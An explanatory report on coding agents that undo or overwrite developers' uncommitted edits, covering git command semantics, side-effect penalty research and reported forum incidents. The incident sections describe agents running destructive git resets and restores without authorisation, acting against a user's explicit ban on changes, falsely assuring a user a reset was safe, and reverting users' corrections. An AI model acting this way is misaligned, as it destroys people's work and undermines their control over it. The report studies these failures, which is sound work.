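# Coding agents that undo or overwrite a person's edits in a shared repository

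## How an agent and a person come to change the same files

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop to complete a software task. Developers often run one on their own machine, in their project folder, and some keep editing the project by hand while the agent works. The agent and the person then change the same files, usually with no lock to prevent conflicting edits. Some users report that an agent restored an old version of a file they had just changed, reset the whole folder, or wrote its own text over theirs.

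In research on impact measures, which try to quantify how much an AI system changes beyond what its task requires, interference means an agent preventing or reversing a change that came from somebody else. Whether a lost edit is interference or an ordinary accident depends partly on what text the agent was working from when it acted, and on what git, the program that keeps the project's history, does to files when a command runs.

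### The agent's loop and the stale copy

A language model only produces text. The program around it, the harness, supplies its tools, runs its commands and decides which of them need a person's approval. The model writes a request, for instance to read a file. The harness carries it out and adds the result to the context, which is all the text the model works from, and the model then writes its next request. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, write such a run as a sequence of pairs, (a₁, o₁), …, (a_T, o_T), where each a is a read, edit or test command and each o is the observation that came back. (Their benchmark, SWE-Touch, has a simulated user edit the code in mid-run.)

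Real sessions also involve a lot of shell use. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected logs of almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to share them. Of about two million tool calls, 14.7% read a file, 14.0% edited one, and more than 45% were shell commands. Calls to git or GitHub's command-line tool made up 10.5% of the total, so it is normal for an agent to run git.

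An observation describes the repository at one moment. If the agent reads a file at step 3 and somebody then changes it, the context still holds the version from step 3. The basic loop doesn't update this stale copy, so either the agent must read the file again or the harness must detect the change and add a notice to the context.

The damage from a stale copy depends on how the agent writes to the file. An edit tool typically searches for one passage and replaces it with another. The search fails if the person has changed that passage, and any changes they made elsewhere in the file survive. A write tool replaces the whole file, so an agent that rebuilds a file from a stale copy removes the person's lines without running any git command, and its context may contain no record of those lines. Write tools, which also create new files, account for only 2.3% of the calls that Baumann and colleagues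 logged, but that figure leaves out shell commands, which can also overwrite files.

Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, took a median of about 20 seconds to finish replying to a prompt, and 55 minutes at the 99.9th percentile. A person has little time to edit a file in 20 seconds. But the context normally carries over from one prompt to the next, so by the tenth prompt the agent may be relying on a long-outdated version of a file it read at the first. Claude Code also rarely checked with the user, stopping to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns.

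### What git keeps, and a small example

A repository is a folder in which git can track changes to files. Willison explains in *Using Git with coding agents* that a commit is a timestamped bundle of these changes, with a message and an author's name. Commits form branches, and HEAD is git's name for the latest commit on the branch in use.

The files on disk are the working tree. The index, or staging area, sits between the working tree and HEAD and holds what the next commit will contain. A person adds changes to it with `git add`. One file can therefore have three versions at once, in HEAD, in the index and in the working tree. An edit that has been added to the index is staged, and one that exists only on disk is unstaged. Both are uncommitted. Files in the index are tracked, and all others in the folder are untracked. Some untracked files are also ignored, meaning that the project is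 configured so that git skips them, as is usually the case for build products.

In this example, a repository has two tracked files. File A contains a date-parsing function that fails one of its tests, and file B contains the program's settings. At the start, all three versions of each file are identical. A developer asks an agent to fix the test. While the agent rewrites part of file A, the developer changes a timeout in file B from 30 seconds to 60 and starts a new file, `notes.txt`.

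Files A and B now differ from HEAD in the working tree, the index still matches HEAD, and `notes.txt` is untracked. `git status` lists A and B as modified but doesn't distinguish the agent's change from the developer's.

Suppose the agent's fix breaks more tests, and the agent goes back to the last commit to start again. The usual command is `git reset --hard`, which returns file A to the committed version, as intended, but also returns file B. The timeout is 30 again, and git has no copy of the version with 60.

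### What the commands do to each kind of edit

The table covers the commands most likely to remove somebody's work. "Stays" means that the command leaves the edit where it was.

| Command | Committed edit | Staged edit | Unstaged edit | Untracked file | Does git keep a copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git reset --hard` | Stays; if the command names an earlier commit, later commits drop off the branch | Gone | Gone | Usually stays, but git may overwrite it | Of commits, yes. Of staged contents, for a time, but without a file name. Of unstaged edits, no |
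| `git restore <path>` or `git checkout -- <path>` | Stays | Stays | Gone | Stays | No |
| `git checkout HEAD -- <path>` | Stays | Gone | Gone | Stays | Of staged contents, for a time, but without a file name. Of unstaged edits, no |
| `git clean -f` | Stays | Stays | Stays | Gone | No |
| `git stash` | Stays | Moves to the stash | Moves to the stash | Stays, unless the command includes `-u` | Yes, until somebody drops the stash entry |
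| `git push --force` | Stays on the local machine; the branch on the server loses any commit that the pushed branch lacks | Stays | Stays | Stays | In any clone that still has the commits; on the server, perhaps for a time |

According to the `git reset` manual page (Git, 2026), the `--hard` option in the first row may overwrite untracked files and removes tracked files that the target commit lacks. In the example, `notes.txt` would normally survive the reset. If the developer had already run `git add notes.txt`, the file would count as tracked and the reset would delete it from the folder, though its contents would remain for a while in git's internal store. Committed work is much safer. Git saves the branch's old tip as `ORIG_HEAD` before moving the branch, so the developer can recover commits even after a reset to an earlier one.

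`git clean` deletes only files that git does not track. According to Git's manual page, it skips ignored files unless it is run with `-x` and, when no path is given, does not enter untracked directories without `-d`. An older edition of the page says the command will not run without `-f` (force) or `-n` (a trial run that deletes nothing), unless somebody has switched that requirement off. The requirement protects a person who types the command by accident, but does little against an agent that routinely includes `-f`.

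People often run the two commands together to get a clean folder. Tan and colleagues gave the agent that prepared their test edits the line `git reset --hard HEAD && git clean -fd` for resetting the repository between trials. That line is right for a test environment with nobody else's work in it. In the example repository, it would remove the new timeout and the notes, and git would have no copy of either.

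Stashing is less destructive than a reset because git saves the changes it removes. The person still sees the timeout in file B go back to 30, as it would after a reset, and may not know to look in the stash unless the agent mentions it. A forced push leaves the local folder alone, but it can remove a colleague's commits from the server's copy of the branch if the pushed branch doesn't include them.

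Willison writes that there is little risk in trying things when merging branches, because "everything in git can always be undone". This is close to true for committed work. His advice on recovering lost code covers code that was committed or stashed, and an edit a person typed a minute ago is usually neither. An editor or backup may have a copy of that edit, but git does not ensure that one exists.

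### Why none of the commands depends on who made a change

Git records an author for each commit, but not for changes in the working tree or the index. Whether the agent saves file A or the developer saves file B, the result is a file whose contents differ from HEAD.

The manual page for `git reset` shows this clearly in tables of what each option does to a file, given the file's contents in the working tree, the index, HEAD and the target commit. In the example, A and B are in the same state, since each differs from HEAD only in the working tree and the target is HEAD. `--hard` returns both files to the committed version, while the more careful options `--keep` and `--merge` leave both as they are. No option reverts A and keeps B, because Git has no information that distinguishes them.

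The careful options handle staged changes differently, again regardless of who made them. If the developer had staged the new timeout, `--merge` would discard it and `--keep` would leave it on disk.

An agent can run `git restore A` and leave B alone, but the agent or its harness has to track who made each change, because git receives only a path. This fails when the agent and the person have both changed the same file, because the command restores the whole file. The author field on commits does not help much. `git reset --hard` drops later commits from the branch regardless of who wrote them, and an agent that uses the developer's git settings commits under the developer's name.

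### How common the setting is

Tan and colleagues analysed the released SWE-chat logs and found repository changes attributed to the user in 59.0% of sessions. They do not describe how they counted, so what the figure means depends on how the dataset assigns authorship.

The developers in SWE-chat had installed a logging tool from Entire.io. During a session, the tool saves temporary checkpoints on a separate "shadow" branch. When the developer commits, it uses them to divide the committed lines into human and agent lines. The agent's share is the number of its lines that survived into the commit, divided by all committed lines. To measure how much of the agent's output survives, Baumann and colleagues replayed every tool call that changed a file, in order, and tagged each line as present before the agent acted or introduced by it. They warn that the log may show inconsistent file states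 and wrong attributions when a person and an agent change one file at the same time, which is the situation this report examines.

A larger problem is that 59.0% may not be the rate of concurrent human edits, meaning changes a person makes after the agent's session has begun. The method covers only lines that reached a commit and does not show when anybody typed them. A developer who changed file B before opening the session, or an hour after the agent finished, may count the same as one who changed it while the agent was working. The method also misses edits that the agent wiped out before the commit, and it excludes sessions where the user abandoned all of the agent's output. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 59.0%.

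Baumann and colleagues' breakdown gives a hint of what the number measures. The person wrote all the committed code in 25.0% of sessions, and both person and agent contributed in another 33.9%, with the agent writing less than 99% of the lines. The total, 58.9%, nearly matches Tan and colleagues' figure, which suggests that they counted sessions in which the person wrote some of the committed lines, although they probably worked from an earlier and smaller release. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) drew 5,785 sessions in 198 repositories from the data for January to April. If Tan and colleagues did count this way, the 33.9% is more relevant, because none of the agent's code reached the commit in the human-only sessions. Even when both contributed, they may have worked in different files or at different times.

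The sample is also narrow. It consists of early adopters with public repositories, about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own code, and 68.8% used Claude Code. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote practically everything rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months, so probably fewer than half of current sessions contain more than a trace of committed human code.

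## When undoing a person's edit counts as interference

A lost edit looks the same on disk whatever caused it. The agent may have put the timeout in file B back to 30 because the change was not part of its plan. It may have lost the change while discarding its own failed fix, or the harness may have written an old version of the file by mistake. Each cause calls for a different repair. Researchers on impact measures reserve the word "interference" for a reversal that the agent has an incentive to cause. They worked out what that means in small simulated worlds, before coding agents were in common use.

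### A penalty for side effects

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A designer who rewards it for carrying a box across a room may forget to subtract anything for a vase it breaks on the way. One remedy is a general penalty for changing things. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this amount after each action:

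r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and sₜ₊₁ is the state that follows. The deviation measure d gives the distance between sₜ₊₁ and the baseline state s′ₜ₊₁, and β sets how much that distance matters. With a suitable β, the agent walks around the vase because breaking it would save only a little time, but it still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

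Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines. The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing. The stepwise inaction baseline, which they adapt from Turner and colleagues, is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

The simplest choice for d is unreachability, which depends on how hard it is to get back to the baseline. Let N be the number of steps from state x to state y. The reachability R(x; y) is the expected value of γᴺ under the best possible policy, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 1, R is the probability of ever reaching y. Unreachability is 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ). Its weakness is that any irreversible action raises it to its maximum of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred.

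Relative reachability deals with this by looking at every state s in the set of all states S:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) · Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

For each state s, relative reachability measures how much less reachable s is now than it was from the baseline, counts any gain as zero, and averages the results over all states. Two vases, each intact or broken, make four possible states. Without discounting, breaking one vase makes two of the four unreachable, a penalty of 1/2, and breaking both makes three unreachable, a penalty of 3/4. A related measure, attainable utility, replaces reachability with the reward the agent could still earn on a set of other goals.

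### The sushi experiment

To test for interference, Krakovna and colleagues built a grid world modeled on a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish of sushi moves one square along the belt after each of the agent's actions, and a person eats it if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. It can take a path that knocks the sushi off the belt or an equally short path that leaves the sushi alone.

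They used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every state, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. A score of 1 is the best possible performance, and 0 means that the agent took the sushi off the belt. With no penalty, the agent scored 0.8. Both paths give the same reward, so it had no reason to prefer either, and it mostly left the sushi alone. The score fell to 0 when the penalty, either relative reachability or attainable utility, was measured against the starting state. It was close to 1 when the penalty was measured against either inaction baseline.

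Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state with sushi in it. An agent penalized for differences from the starting state is penalized for that loss, though it did nothing to cause it, and can avoid the penalty by taking the dish away. An agent compared with the world where it does nothing isn't penalized for letting the person eat, because the person eats the sushi in that world too. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the best, but the agent compared with the starting state still scored 0.

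Because taking the sushi required no extra steps, even a faint incentive would have been enough to make the agent take it, so this result shows the direction of the incentive but little about its strength. A later experiment, in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), gives better evidence of strength because taking the sushi meant a longer walk. Instead of penalizing the agent, the researchers gave it a bonus for staying able to complete possible later tasks. With that bonus alone, the agent interfered once per episode. When the bonus left out tasks that would have become impossible anyway, the agent did not interfere at all. When a small neural network estimated the bonus, the averages were 0.64 and 0.05 interferences per episode, respectively.

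They also give a two-state example that shows how easily the incentive arises. Left alone, the world moves from x₀ to x₁ and cannot return, but the agent can hold it at x₀. Let F(0) and F(1) be the chances that a later task requires x₀ or x₁. The agent does better by holding the world at x₀ whenever F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1). If both chances are 0.5 and γ is 0.99, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.005. The agent can still move from x₀ to x₁ later with little loss, but it can't move back, so it keeps the world at x₀ unless later tasks nearly always need x₁.

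Plain unreachability produced no interference in the 2018 experiment, even with the starting state as the baseline. The belt moves after every action, so the agent can never get back to the start and the penalty stays at 1 whatever it does. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of the work for the DeepMind Safety Research blog, describes this as avoiding interference "arguably, for the wrong reason", because a constant penalty is equivalent to a penalty for each move. The result would not hold in a repository, where Git keeps the committed version of file B and the agent can return to the start. If restoring each file takes one command, discounted unreachability is 1 − γ² when both files have changed and 1 − γ when only file A has, so reverting the developer's edit to file B again lowers the penalty.

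### Counting files in the example repository

A cruder measure, the number d of files that differ from the baseline, makes the three baselines easy to compare. This count is only an illustration and comes from none of the papers. It leaves out `notes.txt`. When the agent's fix to A and the developer's new timeout in B are both in place, the agent can leave both files alone, restore B, undo its own fix, or revert both files with `git reset --hard`.

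| Baseline | What it contains | Leave both files | Put B back to 30 | Undo the fix to A | Reset both files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | A unfixed, B at 30 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Inaction | A unfixed, B at 60 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Stepwise inaction | A fixed, B at 60 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Measured against the starting state, the penalty is 2 for leaving B alone and 1 for reverting it. Any positive β therefore makes reverting the better choice, provided the task's test passes either way. This is the same result as in the sushi example, with a timeout in place of the dish.

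The inaction baseline discourages the agent from reverting the developer's edit. The developer would have raised the timeout to 60 without the agent, so the baseline includes that change, and reverting B raises the penalty from 1 to 2. But the agent's own fix still counts as a difference from the baseline, and undoing only that fix lowers the penalty to 0. An agent that has already collected its reward for the fix would therefore gain by undoing it, which is called offsetting.

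The stepwise baseline removes both incentives. It already contains the fix to A and the new timeout, so the penalty is 0 for doing nothing and 1 for reverting either file. The agent received a penalty of 1 when it made its fix, and no later action can remove that penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues found offsetting in a second grid world, where the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent, the vase breaks. With the inaction baseline and discounted relative reachability, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back, for a score of 0. All the penalties with the stepwise baseline did well.

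A coding agent would have this incentive only if it could act again after collecting its reward. If graders run the tests on the repository in its final state, an agent that has undone its fix fails them. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) propose much the same remedy, rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) object in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that many tasks have no distinct finished state. They add that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also lead the agent to ignore other damage, and that an agent still collecting reward has a reason to avoid being switched off.

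Agents should undo some of their own changes, such as print statements added to find a bug. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) see more danger in undoing changes made long ago, because other people may have made decisions based on them. In a repository, the developer may already be calling a helper function that the agent wrote an hour earlier and considers temporary.

### What changes with relative reachability

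The file count penalizes every difference. Under undiscounted relative reachability, the penalty for leaving file B's timeout at 60 is 0, even against the starting state, because the old version is in git and the agent can still reach every state that it could reach at the start. The agent therefore gains nothing by reverting the edit. The same measure led to interference in the sushi world because eating was irreversible there. With discounting, the agent again has a small incentive to revert, because the old version of B is now one command further away.

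The same property makes the measure poor at protecting against lost edits. R assumes the best possible policy, and an agent with a write tool can produce any text. Under a strict reading, a file the agent has just erased is still reachable, because some policy would retype it word for word. Deleting a week of uncommitted notes would then carry no penalty without discounting and a very small one with it, though nobody may remember what the notes contained. Krakovna and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by estimating reachability only from transitions the agent had experienced. They also suggest giving more weight to states that people value, and learning the weights from human feedback.

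### When the person corrects the agent's own code

The developer's timeout had nothing to do with the agent, but many edits during a session are responses to the agent's work. Suppose the agent's new date parser reads 03/04 as the third of April, and the developer changes one line to make the parser read it as the fourth of March.

Without the agent, there would be no parser to correct. File A therefore counts as one changed file relative to the inaction baseline whether the agent keeps the developer's correction or restores its own line, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to keep the correction. Counting changed lines instead of files can make this worse. If the correction adds a line, it adds a difference from the baseline, and the agent can lower its penalty by removing that line. The stepwise baseline works better because the correction was already in the file before the agent's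 next action. The penalty is 0 if the agent leaves the correction in place and 1 if it reverts it.

*Overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a similar case. An agent pushes a vase to the left, and a person then decides to break it. Had the agent done nothing, the person could not have broken the vase in that place, so a measure that compares the outcome with inaction penalizes the agent. An agent penalized for people's responses has a reason to prevent them, which the author calls clinginess. The proposed solution compares acting with not acting at every step and does not count the person's choices as the agent's impact. The author concedes that an agent can then escape the penalty by getting a person to do the damage. In a repository, for example, an agent could advise the developer to run `git reset --hard` themselves.

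Krakovna and colleagues (2020) illustrate another weakness of the stepwise baseline. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so a stepwise penalty gives the agent no reason to close the door. A similar problem arises in Git when an agent stashes the developer's edit to get a clean folder for its tests. By the file count, the penalty for stashing is 1. From then on, the stepwise baseline has B at 30, so leaving the edit in the stash adds no penalty and restoring it adds another 1. The inaction baseline has B at 60 throughout, which gives the agent a reason to restore the edit. For reasons like this, Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing with inaction from the start, although the 2018 experiments had favoured the stepwise version.

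Neither baseline therefore handles every kind of edit well. Lindner and colleagues similarly call for a new baseline, because existing ones either rule out offsetting or allow both its useful and harmful forms. A good baseline for a repository would probably keep everything other people have done, including their corrections to the agent's code, and count only the agent's own changes. Computing it would require a record of who made each uncommitted edit, which git doesn't keep.

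The inaction baseline is also hard to compute, because it depends on a guess about what the developer would have done without the agent. The developer might have raised the timeout only because the agent's test runs were slowing the machine down. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) prove that their method avoids interference incentives in deterministic worlds. When chance events occur, they would want to compare the agent with a run in which the same events occur, but they see no clear way to do that outside a simulator. A stepwise comparison needs little more than a copy of the files from just before each command. Repositories are a fairly easy setting in one respect, because pausing seldom harms code, whereas Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing is a dangerous default for an agent driving a car.

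### Telling interference from a side effect or a tool fault

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) define interference formally by comparing policies when the task reward is zero, so that only the side-effect term remains. W(π) is what a policy π then earns from the starting state, and π′ is the default policy, for example doing nothing. An interference incentive exists if some policy π* has W(π*) > W(π′), which means the agent would gain by stepping in even if it had no task to do.

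This definition of interference is narrower than the everyday one. It does not cover an agent that removes the developer's edit because the edit makes the target test fail, since the agent is doing so for the sake of the task. That case is a conflict between two instructions, and the right response depends on what the developer wanted.

For an actual lost edit, three questions separate the causes.

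1. Did the tools do what the model asked? If the logged request, carried out as documented, would have left the edit alone, the loss is a tool fault. A harness that restores an old checkpoint without any request from the model would be an example.
2. If the tools worked, was the agent trying to remove that edit? If not, as when `git reset --hard` discards a failed fix and the timeout along with it, the loss is a side effect, however serious.
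3. If the agent did aim at the edit, what was the reason? Where it knew that the change was not its own, and removing it served no part of the task, the loss is interference.

Overwriting a developer's lines from a stale copy of the file usually counts as a side effect, because the tool worked and the model had no information about those lines. It counts as a tool fault if the harness was supposed to block writes to files that had changed since the agent read them but did not.

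The hardest cases depend on what the agent believed. Suppose it sees file B in the output of `git status`, assumes that it changed the file earlier, and restores it to tidy up. The agent meant to undo the edit but thought the edit was its own, so this counts as a side effect. If it had concluded that somebody else made the change and that the change was out of place, the same command would be interference. The model's written reasoning may show what it believed, though a model's account of its reasons is not always reliable.

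Rerunning the session is a better check. An evaluator can keep the text of the edit the same but have the agent, instead of the developer, raise the timeout to 60 earlier in the run. If the agent keeps the 60 when it wrote the value itself but removes it when the developer did, authorship made the difference. If the 60 disappears either way, the agent probably lost it along with its own work or failed to recognise it as somebody else's. The evaluator can also tell the agent about the developer's edit before it acts. If the agent then stops reverting the edit, it was probably working from a stale copy.

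The second check follows Lindner and colleagues, who analyze only side effects that would remain if an oracle supplied the best possible policy for the given reward, and set aside those that come from the learning method. Reverts caused by a penalty based on the starting state pass this check because reverting is the best policy under that penalty, while those caused by a stale copy fail because a fully informed agent would not make them.

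Counts of reverted edits don't distinguish between these causes. In the *SWE-Touch* benchmark, for example, the label "counteract" covers removing, replacing or explicitly rejecting a user's edit, whatever the agent's reason.

### Whether the theory explains what coding agents do

The theory predicts that a particular kind of reward leads to interference, but none of this work shows that anyone trains coding agents with a starting-state penalty. OpenAI has trained some of its coding models not to revert users' edits. When users report that an agent put old code back, the behaviour matches what a starting-state penalty would produce, but that does not establish the cause.

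Few authors have applied these ideas to language models, and those who have mostly study side effects in general. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites the work on side-effect penalties as a forerunner and observes that researchers have mostly considered side effects when evaluating language-model agents and seldom when training them. A typical evaluation is SABench, from *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Across 2,211 runs with 11 models, 15.2% included a violation, and the rate was 38.8% on tasks with ambiguous requests. The benchmark measures side effects but not interference, because none of its four kinds of trap (ambiguity, wrong targets, cascading harm and overreach) is the reversal of somebody else's change. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply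 a penalty modelled on attainable utility to a coding agent's proposed actions, but at run time rather than in training.

A coding agent could still learn something like a starting-state penalty by accident. Reviewers like small diffs, and `git diff HEAD` compares the working tree with the last commit, which is often the state the session started from. If an agent trains in repositories that nobody else touches, every unexpected line in the diff is one it wrote itself, and removing it is good practice. In a shared repository, the same habit would remove the developer's work. This is conjecture, but the author swap described above would help to test it, since an agent with this habit should remove a stray change no matter who made it.

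Two studies found other causes for similar behaviour. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), coding agents took turns on the same code. The researchers showed some of them the edit history to see whether knowing who had made earlier changes would help them preserve each other's work. Those agents overwrote more often, which the study defined as removing at least half of the lines the previous agent had just added. The transcripts suggest that agents often mistook those lines for a failed attempt at their own task, when the lines served a separate requirement. The overwritten work was another agent's, not a person's, and the metric tracks exact lines, so it also counts harmless rewording as removal. Even so, the result counts against the idea that agents overwrite work only because they don't know about it.

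The other study concerns instruction files, in which developers describe a project's conventions for agents. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) examined what agents did when one such file, AGENTS.md, was out of date and contradicted the code. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. Adding one sentence reduced the number of such runs to zero, and Claude Code never rewrote existing code with or without that sentence. The cause was the file, which the agent took as an instruction. The behavior closely resembles the effect of a starting-state penalty, because the agent returns the code to an outdated description and discards what people have done since, but one sentence would hardly have removed an incentive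 that training had built into the model.

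## Reported cases and what the agent did in each

Public accounts of lost edits are mostly forum posts that users wrote shortly after losing work. Few include a transcript, and no poster counts the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so the posts are evidence that a kind of loss happens but not of how often. Most of the cases below come from the forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor's staff answer bug reports there, which may explain the large number of Cursor cases better than any difference between products.

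The cases fall into five groups, based on what removed the edit. Most look like side effects or tool faults, and only two look much like interference.

### Clean-up of changes the agent did not make

In October 2025, a user of Codex CLI posted *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create* on OpenAI's developer forum. The user said that whenever a person changes, adds or moves files while Codex is working, Codex restores those files to the previous commit as "clean up". The two-sentence post gives no version, model or command, and doesn't describe any particular loss. Replies suggested using separate branches and a framework for running several agents on one codebase. Nobody from OpenAI answered in the thread.

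If the description is accurate, this report comes closest to interference, because Codex was singling out changes it had not made and nothing in its task required removing them. The mention of added files fits this reading, since deleting a new, untracked file would normally take a separate command. The user also doesn't mention losing Codex's own uncommitted work, which a reset of the whole folder would have removed.

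How to judge these cases still depends on whether the agent knew the changes were not its own. If it mistook them for the output of a formatter or build script it had run, the loss was a side effect. A log of one such session might show whether it knew, but nobody posted one.

### Manual fixes that vanish at the next prompt

In the second group, the person edits the code between two prompts. A user of Qoder, another editor with an agent, describes this pattern in a 2025 post on Qoder's forum, *Manual Code Edits Lost Between Agent Prompts*. By the user's account, the agent made some changes, the user fixed a faulty part by hand, and the agent's next changes restored the faulty code. The user filed this as a medium-priority improvement request. The thread has no reply from Qoder's makers and mentions no fix.

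A user of Cursor 3.0.16 reported the same thing in 2026 in *Agent reverts my manual edits in between queries*. The user would ask the agent for code that generates a string, correct the string's wording, and then ask the agent to extend the feature. The agent often restored its own wording, and had been doing so for many months. In both products, the lost edits were corrections to the agent's own output. Comparing the agent's actions with inaction does little to protect such edits.

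Cursor's reply makes it less likely that its agent restored the old text because it was working from a stale copy. A staff member wrote that between turns the agent receives a diff of the user's manual edits, with an instruction to leave alone whatever the user has reverted, but that the model sometimes fails to follow this guideline. If the diff arrived as described, the model had the person's correction in its context and wrote the old text anyway. The staff member also said that behaviour differs noticeably between models, which also suggests that the model is the cause. Cursor called the problem a known issue and gave no date for a fix.

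This is still more likely to be a side effect than interference. In *Cursor keeps changing my code on things that were working*, a user complained that the agent undid earlier fixes when asked to fix something else. Those earlier fixes were apparently the agent's own, made in other chats. Cursor's staff replied that this was typical behaviour for agents of this kind, not really a bug. They said that a model given a new task may regenerate nearby code and accidentally lose an older fix. If regeneration removes the agent's fixes as readily as a person's, authorship doesn't determine which lines survive. The comparison is loose because it draws on two different users' experiences, but it supports the same conclusion as an author swap would.

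Models can also lose track of their own recent work. In *Composer 2 keeps reverting and reapplying code changes repeatedly*, Cursor's staff confirmed from logs that the model kept trying to reapply its edits because it had not recognised that they were already in the file. The user did not lose any of their own work.

Some losses look the same to the user but don't involve the model. An older Cursor thread, *Manually written changes are deleted on composer chat start*, describes a user who rejected the agent's change, wrote a different one by hand, and then reran a reworded prompt. Cursor first restored the checkpoint it had saved for the earlier attempt, which deleted the handwritten version, and the undo command did not bring it back. The model did not trigger the restore, so by the first question of the test this is a tool fault, or at least a badly designed feature.

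A second user's report appears with the 2026 Cursor thread and probably belongs with it. That user, on version 3.2.16 (built on 28 April 2026), accepted the agent's changes to a file, edited one line by hand and saved, then found that the file no longer matched the recent edits. Some write operations had also failed or hung. The reported steps include no second prompt, so the model had little opportunity to cause the loss.

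### Git commands that also discard the person's work

The third group has the most cases and the largest losses. In several cases, the agent was rightly trying to remove its own changes but used a command that also removed other people's.

One user asked Cursor to try an idea, then asked it to restore the previous state when the idea failed. Cursor ran `git restore .`, where the dot means the current folder and everything below it. The user reported in *Cursor use Git to revert your work w/o confirmation* that they lost three days of uncommitted work, including some done in Visual Studio, a separate program. They had turned on auto-run, which lets the agent execute commands without asking. Other users told them to commit more often, and no Cursor employee replied in the thread.

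A git command limited to specific files can also discard a person's work. On 18 November 2025, a user of Composer-1, an earlier model made by Cursor, asked for a switch to turn off commits to GitHub. According to *Bug Report* (2025), the agent added the switch across several files even though the user had written in capitals that it must make no changes without permission. It then tried to undo its changes by running `git checkout HEAD --` on those files, which also discarded the other uncommitted changes in them but left the rest of the project untouched. The report doesn't identify the lost work and in one place calls it only "potentially uncommitted". A Cursor employee called the incident a serious safety issue, escalated it as high priority and asked for the session's request IDs. The thread closed without anyone posting the IDs or reporting a fix.

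Both are side effects, because the agent meant to remove only its own work.

Agents can also lose work while preparing a commit. In May 2026, a user with about 20 changed files asked Composer 2, a later Cursor model, for a pull request (a proposal to merge a set of commits) containing only the interface changes. The model prepared it correctly, but the other changes, about three quarters of the progress made in that chat, disappeared. In *Composer 2 deleted pending changes*, the user asked whether the wording of the request was to blame. Cursor's staff said it wasn't, and that the model should have first stashed the other changes or put them on a backup branch. They added the case to an existing ticket and gave no date for a fix. Much of the lost work was probably the agent's own, since it came from the same chat, but the loss again looks like a side effect of the task.

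The bibliography case is harder to classify. A user of Cursor 2.3.35, built in January 2026, showed the agent the output of `git status` and told it not to commit certain files. The agent ran `git restore` on a bibliography file, `Biblio/ref.bib`. According to the user's report, *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*, several new entries disappeared, and neither git nor Cursor's own history had a copy. The agent named the file, so the problem was not an overly broad command. Discarding the entries did nothing for the task, because keeping a file out of a commit only requires not staging it. If the agent also knew that the user had written the entries, this is interference.

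The agent may have innocently misread "don't commit these" as "get rid of these", or it may have meant to run `git restore --staged`, which removes a change from the index without altering the file on disk, and left off the flag. Cursor's staff confirmed from a screenshot that the agent had run the command, but the screenshot doesn't show why. They called the problem a known issue, and the thread closed with no fix announced. Another user objected that this wasn't a bug because the command had executed successfully. That does rule out a fault in the tool, though not an error by the agent.

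In other cases, nobody had asked the agent to discard anything. A user of Cursor 0.48.8, running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wanted the syntax of a git command for a colleague. The agent gave the right `git fetch` command, then ran `git reset --hard origin/main`, which reset the user's tracked files to the last fetched version of the server's main branch. The user reported in the thread *I asked it a git question, it ran `git reset --hard origin/main`* that this removed hours of work. The user recovered all of it in about half an hour from the editor's timeline, which keeps snapshots of files outside git. The agent seems to have gone on to the next step of its own answer, and nothing suggests that it was targeting the user's edits, so this too is a side effect. No Cursor employee replied in the thread.

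The Claude Code cases are known mostly at second hand. Zhang's article *Claude Code's Silent Git Reset* mentions two issues from the product's public tracker in passing. In issue 7232, Claude Code told the user that running `git reset --hard` was safe, then ran it without authorisation and destroyed hours of work. The false assurance suggests that it had overlooked the uncommitted changes, which would make the loss a side effect. In issue 8072, Claude Code repeatedly reverted code revisions, but Zhang gives the case only one line, which is too little to classify it. Zhang reports no reply from Anthropic to either issue. The article is about issue 40710, whose reporter turned out to have blamed the wrong program.

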